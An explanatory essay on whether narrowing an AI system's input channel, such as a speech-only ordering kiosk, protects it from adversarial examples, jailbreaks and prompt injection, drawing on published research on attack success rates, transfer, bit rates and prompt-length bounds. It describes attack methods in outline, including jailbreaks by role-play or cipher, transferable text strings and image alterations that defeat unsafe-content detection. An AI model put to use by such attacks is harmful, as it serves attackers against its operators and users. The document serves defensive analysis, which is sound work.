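# Does restricting how people can give input to an AI system protect it from attack?

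## What is an input channel, and what is restricting one supposed to achieve?

An input channel is a route by which signals reach an AI model, such as a keyboard, microphone, camera, touch screen or motion sensor. An adversarial input is any input that someone makes to cause behaviour the system's owner does not want. Some designers restrict input channels, for example by removing the keyboard or replacing free text with buttons, in the hope that fewer adversarial inputs will reach the model.

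Suppose a restaurant kiosk accepts orders only by speech and uses a language model to turn what customers ask for into an order. Its designer has read that attackers can make language models misbehave by pasting in long strings of odd characters found by computer search. Nobody can type or paste such a string into the kiosk, so the designer concludes that it is safe from this attack.

The kiosk is imaginary, but restaurants already use speech ordering on a large scale. The voice AI at Checkers & Rally's, an American burger chain, has processed more than 11 million drive-through orders this year (PYMNTS, 2026, *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*). Taco Bell had voice ordering at over 890 restaurants in 38 states by July (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). Employees still step in often. When QSR Magazine's mystery shoppers watched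 AI take orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, the AI completed 40% of them without an employee, double the share of the year before (PYMNTS, 2026). An employee who overhears a strange order is a safeguard, so as employees step in less, protection depends more on the channel and the model.

### How text, sound and images reach a model

A language model computes with numbers, so any input must first be converted into numbers. For text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the message into short pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Sound and images can also be converted into tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss family of models built this way. Its vocabulary has 131,072 entries for text. Another program divides a picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and gives each block one of 131,072 image codes, so a picture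 of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Sound becomes 40 tokens a second, each drawn from 4,096 codes. The model therefore receives typed sentences, spoken orders and photographs all as sequences of whole numbers.

Many models don't use such codes for sound and pictures. In a common design, a separate network called an encoder turns the signal into continuous values and passes them to the model. Some newer models take in raw pixels and raw audio without an encoder. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses encoders. Text goes through a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 250,000. Sound becomes a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, and an encoder turns that into one frame for about every 160 milliseconds. Images have their own encoder.

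A designer can at least count the distinct inputs that could reach the model if they are encoded as a list of codes. Continuous values allow vastly more inputs, and slight changes in the signal can carry through to the model. Slight changes can sometimes alter codes too. Xu and colleagues found that running their image tokenizer at a lower numerical precision would alter 7% of the codes.

The kiosk could also be a transcribe-first system, in which one program turns speech into text and the language model gets only the text. Tone of voice and background music then reach only the transcription program. That program is usually a trained model too, and an attacker can also try to fool it.

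### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way a person would ignore, so that a model misreads it. For example, adding a faint hiss to a recording of a customer ordering a small tea might make a transcription program write down an order for a large coffee. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, describe a similar attack, in which researchers with full access to a speech recognition program adjusted a recording little by little until it produced the transcript they wanted. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They criticise studying only tiny changes to an existing input, since real attackers are often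 free to build one from scratch.

A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor trained to give only hints might give the full answer after a pupil rewords the question. The model may interpret the input correctly, and the failure is in how it responds.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page about bread, and the page contains a line telling AI systems to write in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the injection has worked. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from instructions that users enter themselves, which they also call prompt injection. They attribute the weakness to generative models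 combining data and instructions in one channel.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, uses the percentage of test cases that produce the unwanted behaviour, with the model set to always give the same answer to the same input.

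Deployed models often give different answers to the same request, so an attack's measured success rate depends on how tries are counted. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker who can try each request fifty times will succeed on about 92% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons mix such different measures or rely on judges that measure success badly. A lower success rate for a speech attack than for a text attack is therefore weak evidence that speech is safer, unless both experiments used the same requests, number of tries and standard of success.

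What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to an input will push the output in the desired direction. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer at the kiosk, can only submit inputs and see what comes back. But Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on an openly released model can also work on a closed one, so a customer could prepare an input at home using full access to a similar model, then bring it to the kiosk.

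### Producible, accepted and effective inputs

The kiosk designer infers from "customers cannot say that" that "the model cannot receive that", and then that "the model will not misbehave", but each claim is about a different set of inputs.

Producible inputs are those an attacker can make with the means available. A person can use their voice to speak, sing and make many other noises. With a phone, they can also produce any sound it can play, so the set of producible inputs depends on the attacker's tools as well as their voice.

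Accepted inputs are the ones the interface passes on. Unless the designer adds a check, an ordinary microphone passes on any sound within its range of pitch and loudness, whether it comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Making an interface more convenient often means accepting more inputs. For example, Checkers & Rally's customers can switch between English and Spanish within one order.

An input is effective if the model responds to it as the attacker wants, whether or not it makes sense to people. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which voice-controlled devices acted on sounds that human listeners could not understand.

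If P, A and E are the sets of producible, accepted and effective inputs, an attack needs an input in all three, so the system is safe from attack through this channel only when P ∩ A ∩ E is empty. Making A smaller helps only if it removes effective inputs that attackers could have produced. A kiosk that cuts customers off after ten words accepts far fewer inputs, but an attack is still possible if some ordinary eight-word sentence is effective.

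The designer controls A, and the attacker mostly controls P. "No human could make that sound" describes a limit on P, which protects the kiosk only if the interface can tell human sounds from others. Gilmer and colleagues also separate physical limits from the range of inputs open to an attacker. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has to put something real in front of its camera, but it can be any object.

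### Narrow in what sense?

Expressiveness is the number of distinct inputs a channel can deliver to the model, usually measured in bits. It is easy to confuse with speed, the number of attempts the system allows, and the feedback an attacker gets after each attempt.

In a cash machine, the number of possible inputs, the bit rate, the number of tries and the feedback are easy to distinguish. A four-digit code allows 10,000 different inputs, or about 13 bits. The bit rate depends on how fast a person can press the keys. The bank blocks the card after three wrong codes, so a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. The machine reports only whether the whole code is right or wrong. If it instead marked each digit as right or wrong, ten tries would always be enough to find the code, even with the same keypad and the same number of possible codes.

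Research on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, makes similar distinctions. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines a query budget as the maximum number of queries an attacker may make for each input before the attack counts as a failure. How much each answer reveals is a separate variable, and attacks are hardest when the model returns only a label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks with few queries, with partial information and with labels alone. The attacks fooled a standard image classifier in these settings, and an attack also succeeded against Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. These results are for 2018 systems, but they are a reason not to assume that limiting feedback is enough to protect a model.

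Vassilev and colleagues list limits on the number of queries and limits on the detail of the output as separate measures, and claim only that each may make attacks harder. Removing the keyboard from a kiosk changes the expressiveness and bit rate of the input, but limits neither the number of queries nor the detail of the output. A patient customer can still place one order after another and listen to what the kiosk reads back.

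### The user and the third party

The attacker may be someone other than the user. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by a system's main user from attacks by a third party who plants material for the system to read, and they note that these third-party attacks often harm the user.

Attackers can use sound in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a television advertisement or a voicemail that makes a home voice assistant buy something or unlock a security system. The attacker has a reason to disguise the command only if someone who would object can hear it, and only if the device doesn't reveal the attack by confirming the purchase aloud.

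A third party might be heard at the kiosk through a car radio. The model might also read menu updates, customer reviews or notes on a loyalty account, which all arrive as text regardless of the microphone the designer chose. The designer has to consider what a hostile customer can produce at the counter, but guarding against third parties also means finding every route by which outside material reaches the model, including routes nobody thought of as input.

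### The argument for restriction

Spelled out, the designer's case has three premises:

1. Attacks need unusual inputs, of a kind that ordinary use does not produce.
2. A narrow channel excludes unusual inputs.
3. Attackers cannot get round the channel.

If all of them hold, the channel keeps attacks out. Each is a factual claim that may hold for some systems but not others.

Some jailbreaks need unusual inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe one family that puts a request into a form far from anything in the model's safety training, such as a cipher or a less common language. They describe another that sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example through role-play, and this can be done in everyday words. The Express Tribune's *Taco Bell puts AI drive-thru on hold after getting trolled* (2025) covers a customer who ordered 18,000 cups of water,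 also in ordinary language. The useful experiment is to confine attackers to ordinary language and measure how much less often they succeed.

Whether a narrow channel excludes unusual inputs depends on how much the interface accepts beyond what people normally send. A fair test lets attackers bring equipment and try to get unusual inputs through the real sensor. A test with unaided volunteers measures only how the system fares against people who have not prepared.

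Gilmer and colleagues use a stop sign to illustrate how an attacker can get around the channel. Researchers have worked hard on markings that make a self-driving car misread the sign, but a vandal can simply knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. For the kiosk, the equivalent might be using a phone app to send typed orders to the same model.

### Defence and delay

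A restriction is a defence if an attacker who knows about it, adapts to it and has plenty of time still fails, or succeeds only with a small probability that the designer can state in advance. It is a delay if it only raises the time, money or skill that an attack takes. The cash machine's three-try rule doesn't stop a thief who watches the owner type the code, but it is a defence against guessing, because even a skilled thief has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen code.

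What a restriction can achieve depends largely on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues separate reactive defences, which respond to attacks already in use, from proactive ones, which have to withstand attacks not yet devised. They count 18 proposed defences against adversarial examples that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. They also offer a check on experiments, which they call hardness inversion. If a system appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one, it probably has not been tested properly. Applied to channels, this means that if a wide channel carries everything a narrow one does and more, the best possible attack on the wide channel must do at least as well as the best on the narrow one. A study that finds otherwise has probably missed an attack.

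Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, so most protective measures are based on experience and a new attack may defeat them. Even if many attacks on a kiosk have failed, it may still be breakable with more time. Designers would have better evidence of security if the interface were small enough for them to check every possible input. For example, a kiosk with twenty buttons that accepts one to three presses per order has 8,420 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

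Delaying an attacker can be useful. Gilmer and colleagues observe that imperfect malware detectors can still be worth running when evading them takes enough effort. An extra day's work may deter nearly everyone if the most they can get from the kiosk is a free milkshake, but it is a small obstacle if the same model can issue refunds or open customers' payment records.

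## How much control does each bit of input give an attacker?

The twenty-button kiosk accepts 8,420 different orders, while a microphone accepts more sounds than anyone could list. Both can be measured in bits. Choosing one of N equally likely inputs takes log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs. One bit can specify 2 inputs, ten bits 1,024, and twenty bits 1,048,576. Choosing one of the kiosk's orders takes about 13 bits.

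If every bit of input gave an attacker a fixed amount of control, a designer could work out how narrow to make the input channel. Experiments have found something close to a fixed rate for one task, dictating a model's output token by token, but attackers often have easier goals.

### How many bits can a person produce?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people produce information at about 10 bits per second, based on measurements from typing, video games, memory contests and laboratory tasks. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six that the number of keys on a keyboard would suggest, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) reported an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000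 volunteers, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

The figure of 10 is a round number. The activities in Zheng and Meister's table range from 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. Pointing devices fall at or below the low end of that range. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface.

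For speech, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated a higher rate in 2019, about 39 bits per second. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a release from the French national research organisation CNRS, the 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable. Speakers of the denser languages produce fewer syllables per second, so all the languages come out near the same rate. Zheng and Meister calculate only 13 bits per second for spoken English, because they assume 160 words a minute and again allow one bit per character. The two figures differ mainly in how they count predictability. The higher one is the safer assumption for a defender.

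Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, disputes that the estimate of 10 bits per second applies to all human behaviour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for the limit on conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

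The dispute matters little for a keyboard, since people choose their words and keys deliberately, but it matters more for a microphone. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key harder produces the same letter, so the extra force isn't counted. A speaker's pitch, breathing and timing don't change the transcript, so they aren't counted either, but a microphone picks them up and an audio language model may respond to them.

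These rates also don't limit how much an attacker can prepare. An attacker can spend a month and a great deal of computing power choosing a sentence, then say it in five seconds. Typing speed is more of an obstacle to the strings of odd characters that worried the kiosk designer, unless the attacker can paste them. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and Zheng and Meister note that they slow down sharply when the characters are random.

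### What different channels can carry

The table gives the number of bits in some common inputs. The figure for high-quality sound, from Xie and Alanwar, is 705,600 bits per second for one ear at CD quality (44,100 measurements a second at 16 bits each). The image is small by current standards and has three 8-bit colour values per pixel.

| Input | What the count includes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 2 choices | 1 |
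| A move in Go | at most 361 points, or a pass | at most 8.5 |
| An order on the twenty-button kiosk | 8,420 combinations | 13 |
| One token | 50,000 vocabulary entries | 15.6 |
| Ten seconds of speech, as words | 39 bits per second | about 390 |
| Ten seconds of sound, as Apertus 1.5 tokens | 400 tokens from 4,096 codes | 4,800 |
| Ten seconds of telephone speech | 4,750 to 23,850 bits per second | 47,500 to 238,500 |
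| A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 values of 8 bits | about 1.2 million |
| Ten seconds of CD-quality sound, one channel | 705,600 bits per second | about 7 million |

Ten seconds of speech therefore contains about 390 bits as words and about 7 million as a waveform, roughly 18,000 times as many. Nearly all of the waveform's capacity encodes things other than the words, including the speaker's voice, the room, the background noise, and many variations that no listener would notice. An attacker who alters a recording without changing the words a person hears uses only this remaining capacity.

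Compression reduces the number of bits in speech but still leaves many more than the words alone carry. Telephone systems discard most of the signal while keeping speech intelligible, and even their lowest rate carries about 120 times as many bits as the words. The sound tokens of the Apertus 1.5 models carry about 12 times as many bits as the words.

The larger figures are upper limits because they count every possible file, including the vast majority that sound like hiss or look like static. Noise in a real room or camera also makes many similar files indistinguishable. An unaided speaker can produce only a small fraction of the possible audio files, conveying 39 bits per second in words through a microphone that accepts 705,600.

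### An exchange rate between input and output

An image classifier might sort pictures made of 150,528 numbers into 1,000 classes. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested the hypothesis that this mismatch is a main reason why adversarial examples exist. When a picture can be altered in far more directions than there are classes, every class tends to have a region close to any given picture, so a small change can move the picture into whichever class the attacker wants. On this view, attacks should become harder as the output grows relative to the part of the input that the attacker controls.

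With language models, Fort could vary the size of both the input and the output. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᵗ possible continuations of t tokens, so demanding a longer exact continuation enlarges the output. For the input, Fort altered activations, here the list of numbers that the model substitutes for each token before doing anything else. In the smallest Pythia model, each token becomes 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, whereas choosing the token itself takes only 15.6 bits.

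In each trial Fort picked a random context and a random target of t tokens. With white-box access, Fort then adjusted the activations of the first *a* tokens step by step, until the model's top prediction matched every token of the target or the search ran out of steps. The longest target that succeeded half the time followed a simple law:

t_max = κa

An attacker who controls the activations of twice as many input tokens can dictate twice as much output. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate for each input token they control in this way. When Fort let the attacker change only half the numbers in each activation, or required one change to work on two contexts at once, the attacker could dictate only about half as many output tokens, as the hypothesis predicts.

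To compare models, Fort converted κ into an attack resistance, χ, the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one bit of output:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

Here d is the number of values in each activation and p is the number of bits per value. For the smallest Pythia model, the resistance is 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) = 21.7.

| Model | Parameters | Values per activation (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
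|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

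Fort summarises the resistance as about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit, which fits the Pythia models to within about one bit. The other three models were more resistant, and Phi-1 needed 49. The largest Pythia model also had a smaller multiplier than the next largest, although its activations contain more values. The resistance is only roughly regular within one family of models, so a designer couldn't safely treat it as a constant.

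Fort also tried the more familiar attack of replacing tokens, but only on Pythia-70M. It took about 8 input tokens to dictate one output token, a multiplier of 0.12, so controlling one token's activations dictated about 200 times as many output tokens as controlling the token itself. Replacing tokens was still more efficient per bit, with a resistance of 8.3, compared with 21.7 for attacking activations. Most of the advantage of attacking activations comes from the number of bits they offer. Fort concludes that turning input into tokens is, in some sense, a powerful defence, because it takes most of those bits away from the attacker.

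The comparison matters when choosing an input channel because many models receive images and sounds as continuous values, which are closer to activations than to typed tokens. But an attacker who controls an image doesn't control the activations directly, because an encoder usually processes the image first. Fort did not test an encoder.

Several features of the experiments limit what they imply about systems in use. The models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023, and the attacker had full access to their internals. The search methods may have missed shorter attacks, in which case the models are less resistant than the results suggest. The most important limitation is that Fort required the model to reproduce a string of random tokens exactly. Few attackers need such exact output. For example, a customer trying to get a free milkshake from a kiosk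 would accept any wording that granted it.

### How long does a prompt have to be?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied a smaller goal, getting the model to output a single chosen token. They borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state, and called an output reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce it. For each of 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for a short prompt that, placed in front of the passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for the next token.

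With prompts of at most ten tokens, Bhargava and colleagues could make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b predict the token that actually came next in over 97% of passages. In a smaller test, they succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely. The rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46% when they drew targets from the whole range of likelihood. Still, prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to turn some of the lowest-ranked tokens into the model's top prediction.

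The 46% figure is close to Fort's result on a model a hundredth of the size, where an attacker needed about 12 input tokens to dictate one random token half the time. The two studies used different search methods and placed the attack differently, so the agreement could be partly luck. But it suggests that the ratio of roughly ten input tokens per dictated token is not specific to one tiny model.

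Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The limit concerns the part of the layer's output for the fixed text alone that is at right angles to the desired output. If the size of that part exceeds kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it, so the layer cannot produce the desired output. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and how large the numbers representing a token can be. Because the limit grows in proportion to k, a longer prompt can reach more outputs.

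Defenders would like this kind of guarantee because it rules out every prompt up to a certain length, including those nobody has thought of. But the proof covers only one layer. A working model stacks many layers with other components in between, so the proof doesn't establish a limit for a complete model.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what length is enough to make a model misbehave, without fixing its exact words. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

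P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The ill-behaved source, P₋, starts with a small weight α. A prompt that resembles its writing acts as evidence that the text comes from that source, so the model gives it more weight in what follows. If each sentence of the prompt supplies at least β units of evidence on average, a misbehaving prompt exists with this many sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the ill-behaved source's. For Llama models and two sample behaviours, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With middling values of 24 and 8, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about three and a half sentences. If further training made the ill-behaved source a thousand times less likely and left β unchanged, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence. Because the required length grows only with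 the logarithm of 1/α, a few sentences can be enough to elicit a behaviour that is extremely rare in normal use.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, used it to generate sentences, and gave those sentences to the original as a prompt. They estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and it did change at around that length. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. The copy is only a stand-in for the ill-behaved source in the theory, because nobody can extract such a source from a real model. Disagreeable remarks are also a much milder failure than the ones developers train hardest against.

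Three further theorems cover common protections. With a preset instruction, the prompt length that guarantees misbehaviour grows in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. In a conversation the attacker needs more text in total, because each polite reply from the model counts as evidence for the well-behaved source, but the attacker can spread that text over many short turns.

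Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could therefore serve as a guardrail "in theory". But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and a shorter prompt may also work, so capping messages just below that length would not guarantee safety. A cap on each message also does not limit the length of the whole conversation. The theorems assume that the ill-behaved source differs measurably from the other one and stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt. If training removed a behaviour altogether, α would be zero and the theorems would no longer apply.

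### When a short message is enough

Security researchers met a similar problem in covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information out of a protected system. They used to judge a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information over the long run. Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang argued in *Covert Channels: Here to Stay?* (1994) that capacity alone is a poor guide, because a channel with zero capacity can still carry a short message. They proposed a small message criterion, under which the designer decides how long a message to tolerate and how quickly and accurately it may get through.

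Suppose a leak takes one second to carry its first bit, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its average rate falls towards zero, so its capacity is zero. It still delivers ten bits in about 17 minutes, and ten bits may be enough to identify the informant among a thousand employees.

The same objection applies to measuring adversarial inputs by capacity, although they travel into the system rather than out of it. Dictating a random string takes many bits because the attacker has to supply all of its content. An attacker who wants something the model can already produce only has to identify it. Zheng and Meister use the game Twenty Questions to show that 20 yes/no answers can pick out one item from about a million. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes only a few bytes because the listener already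 knows what a car is.

A large language model stores a lot of information, so a short request can produce a long answer. Twenty bits could select one of a million recipes, each several pages long, and almost all the information in the answer would come from the model. The figures from Wolf and colleagues are consistent with this. Their range for log 1/α, converted from natural logarithms, is about 26 to 43 bits. At 39 bits per second, a person speaks that much information in about a second, although the sentences in their experiment took longer because only part of each one counted as evidence.

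Some attacks require the attacker to supply specific content, such as the account number a payment system should send money to. Ten random digits are only about 33 bits, which is easy to enter by speech or typing. But limited input capacity would be a serious obstacle to an attacker who had to deliver a whole program or a long exact text through a handful of buttons.

The damage a message can do also depends on what the system does with it. A yes/no button carries only one bit, but that is enough for an attacker to obtain a customer's payment records if the button controls whether the system releases them.

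### Channels small enough to check

The number of bits is a better guide to whether a defender can test every input a channel accepts. A 20-bit channel accepts 1,048,576 inputs, and a computer that tests a hundred a second will finish in about three hours. The defender then knows which inputs cause trouble and can block them or fix the system before an attacker finds them.

Ten seconds of speech carries 390 bits of information, enough for about 2.5 × 10¹¹⁷ different inputs. A computer testing a trillion of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁷ years to get through them all. Testing every input is impractical even for very short text. At a hundred tests a second, a defender could try every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 in about ten months, but every sequence of three would take around 40,000 years.

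The usual substitute for testing every input is testing a sample, which can show that typical inputs are safe but can miss the exceptional ones attackers look for. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the inputs in a 390-bit channel worked as an attack, more than 10¹⁷ such inputs would exist, but no realistic sample would contain any. An attacker with white-box access to a similar model can search for them directly instead of sampling at random.

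A defender can check even a small channel only if three conditions hold. The defender needs a reliable way to recognise a bad result. The model has to give the same response each time, or the defender has to repeat each test often enough to catch rare failures. Everything else the model reads must stay fixed. If the twenty-button kiosk's model reads customer reviews as well as button presses, the defender can test all 8,420 orders on Monday and still know little about what will happen after someone posts a new review on Tuesday.

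Memory undermines checking in the same way. If the kiosk's model remembers earlier orders, two orders in a row make about 71 million possible inputs, and three make about 600 billion. Thirty orders carry as many bits as ten seconds of speech. In Go, an extreme case, each move carries at most 8.5 bits, but a game lasts hundreds of moves, and people have beaten very strong programs with sequences of legal moves. To keep the kiosk checkable, a designer can clear the model's memory after every order, so that each one is chosen from the same 8,420 inputs however many orders a customer places. Forms that accept only a date or a quantity can also keep the number of inputs small.

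## Is typed text safer than images and sound?

Typed text carries fewer bits than a photograph or a recording. Adversarial inputs are also harder for a computer to find in text, because text consists of separate symbols and can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. But this does little to stop an attacker who writes ordinary sentences.

### Why separate symbols are harder to search

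An attacker with white-box access to a model that reads images can calculate how sensitive the output is to each value in a picture. The result, called the gradient, shows which way to move every value and how much difference a small move will make. If the picture has n values with sensitivities g₁ to gₙ, and the attacker moves each by at most ε, the output shifts by up to about

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

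Even a small image has so many pixel values that changes too faint to notice can add up to a large effect. The same is true of sound, because each measurement in a waveform can also change slightly.

This estimate holds only for small changes, which text doesn't allow. An attacker can calculate a gradient for the numbers that represent a token, but the improved numbers usually match no token in the vocabulary, and switching to the nearest real token may lose the improvement. The attacker has to try replacements instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token message has about a million ways to replace one token and about half a trillion ways to replace two.

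In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chat models produce a toxic phrase, using two published search methods that could each change up to 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time and the other at most 1%.

The search methods could have failed against Vicuna because it was robust or because the methods were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They tried huge numbers of short token sequences on GPT-2, an older model, until they found some that made it produce a particular rare token. They then tested whether the search methods could find any sequence with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of the cases, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The methods missed attacks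 that existed, so their failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe.

With images, the same researchers succeeded every time on all four open vision-language models they tried. LLaVA needed image changes only a fifth to a third as large as the other three did. Because images could push these language models into toxic output, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that could too.

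Andy Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture the same year with a stronger text search. The strings it found on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The difficulty of searching text had protected these models only until someone wrote a better algorithm.

### Do image attacks work on closed models?

Carlini and colleagues had full access to the models they attacked with images. Attackers without that access rely on transfer, in which an input they prepare on an open model also works on a closed one.

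Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They made images that jailbroke either one model or eight at once, then tried them on other models. Every image worked on the models it was made for, but almost none worked on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

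The images did transfer to near-copies of the attacked model. On models that differed from it only in having extra training data, an image raised the harmfulness of answers, as scored by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Images made to attack eight close relatives of a target worked almost perfectly on most targets, but outsiders rarely have that many close relatives of a closed model. Further training of the attacked model also removed most of an image's effect. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they had not shown transfer to be impossible.

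The results were puzzling because text jailbreaks transfer between language models and altered pictures transfer between image classifiers. To explain them, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that an attack can change either the data that all models receive or a model's internal representation of that data, which differs between models.

Their simplest case has two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and combines them using weights w:

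f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the same internal numbers transformed by a matrix Q, with its weights adjusted to compensate. A change to x affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, the effect on the second is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the effect on the first. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.6%.

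On this account, an image acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its internal numbers, because an encoder converts the picture into the language model's representation. Text, by contrast, is data that the models share. Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks using two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Some worked on every request and some on none, so text jailbreaks transferred better than image jailbreaks had, but far from reliably. The account also depends on what counts as data and what counts as representation, since all these models receive the picture itself in the same form.

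A later attack transferred better to other models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues made one image using a single small open model. Four other open models complied with about 6% of one set of harmful requests without an attack, about a quarter with the researchers' special wording alone, and 58% with both the wording and the image.

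The average attack success rate rose from 20% to 32% on three small closed models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The researchers left out the most harmful requests in this test. They also didn't report results for the wording alone, so it's unclear how much the image contributed.

Making a model misread a picture has proved much easier than jailbreaking it. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs so that models would describe a different scene. They used only open image encoders and never queried the target models while making the pictures. The attack succeeded on 77% of pictures on average across ten commercial models, including 77% for GPT-5.4 and 82% for Claude 4.6. It counted as a success when a judge model scored the similarity between the target model's description and a description of the intended scene above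 a set threshold. When the researchers halved the largest change allowed to any pixel value, average success on six of the models fell from 81% to 48%.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it. Nie and colleagues also asked models to check pictures for unsafe content. The alterations cut GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe pictures from 76% to 9%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 66% to 1%.

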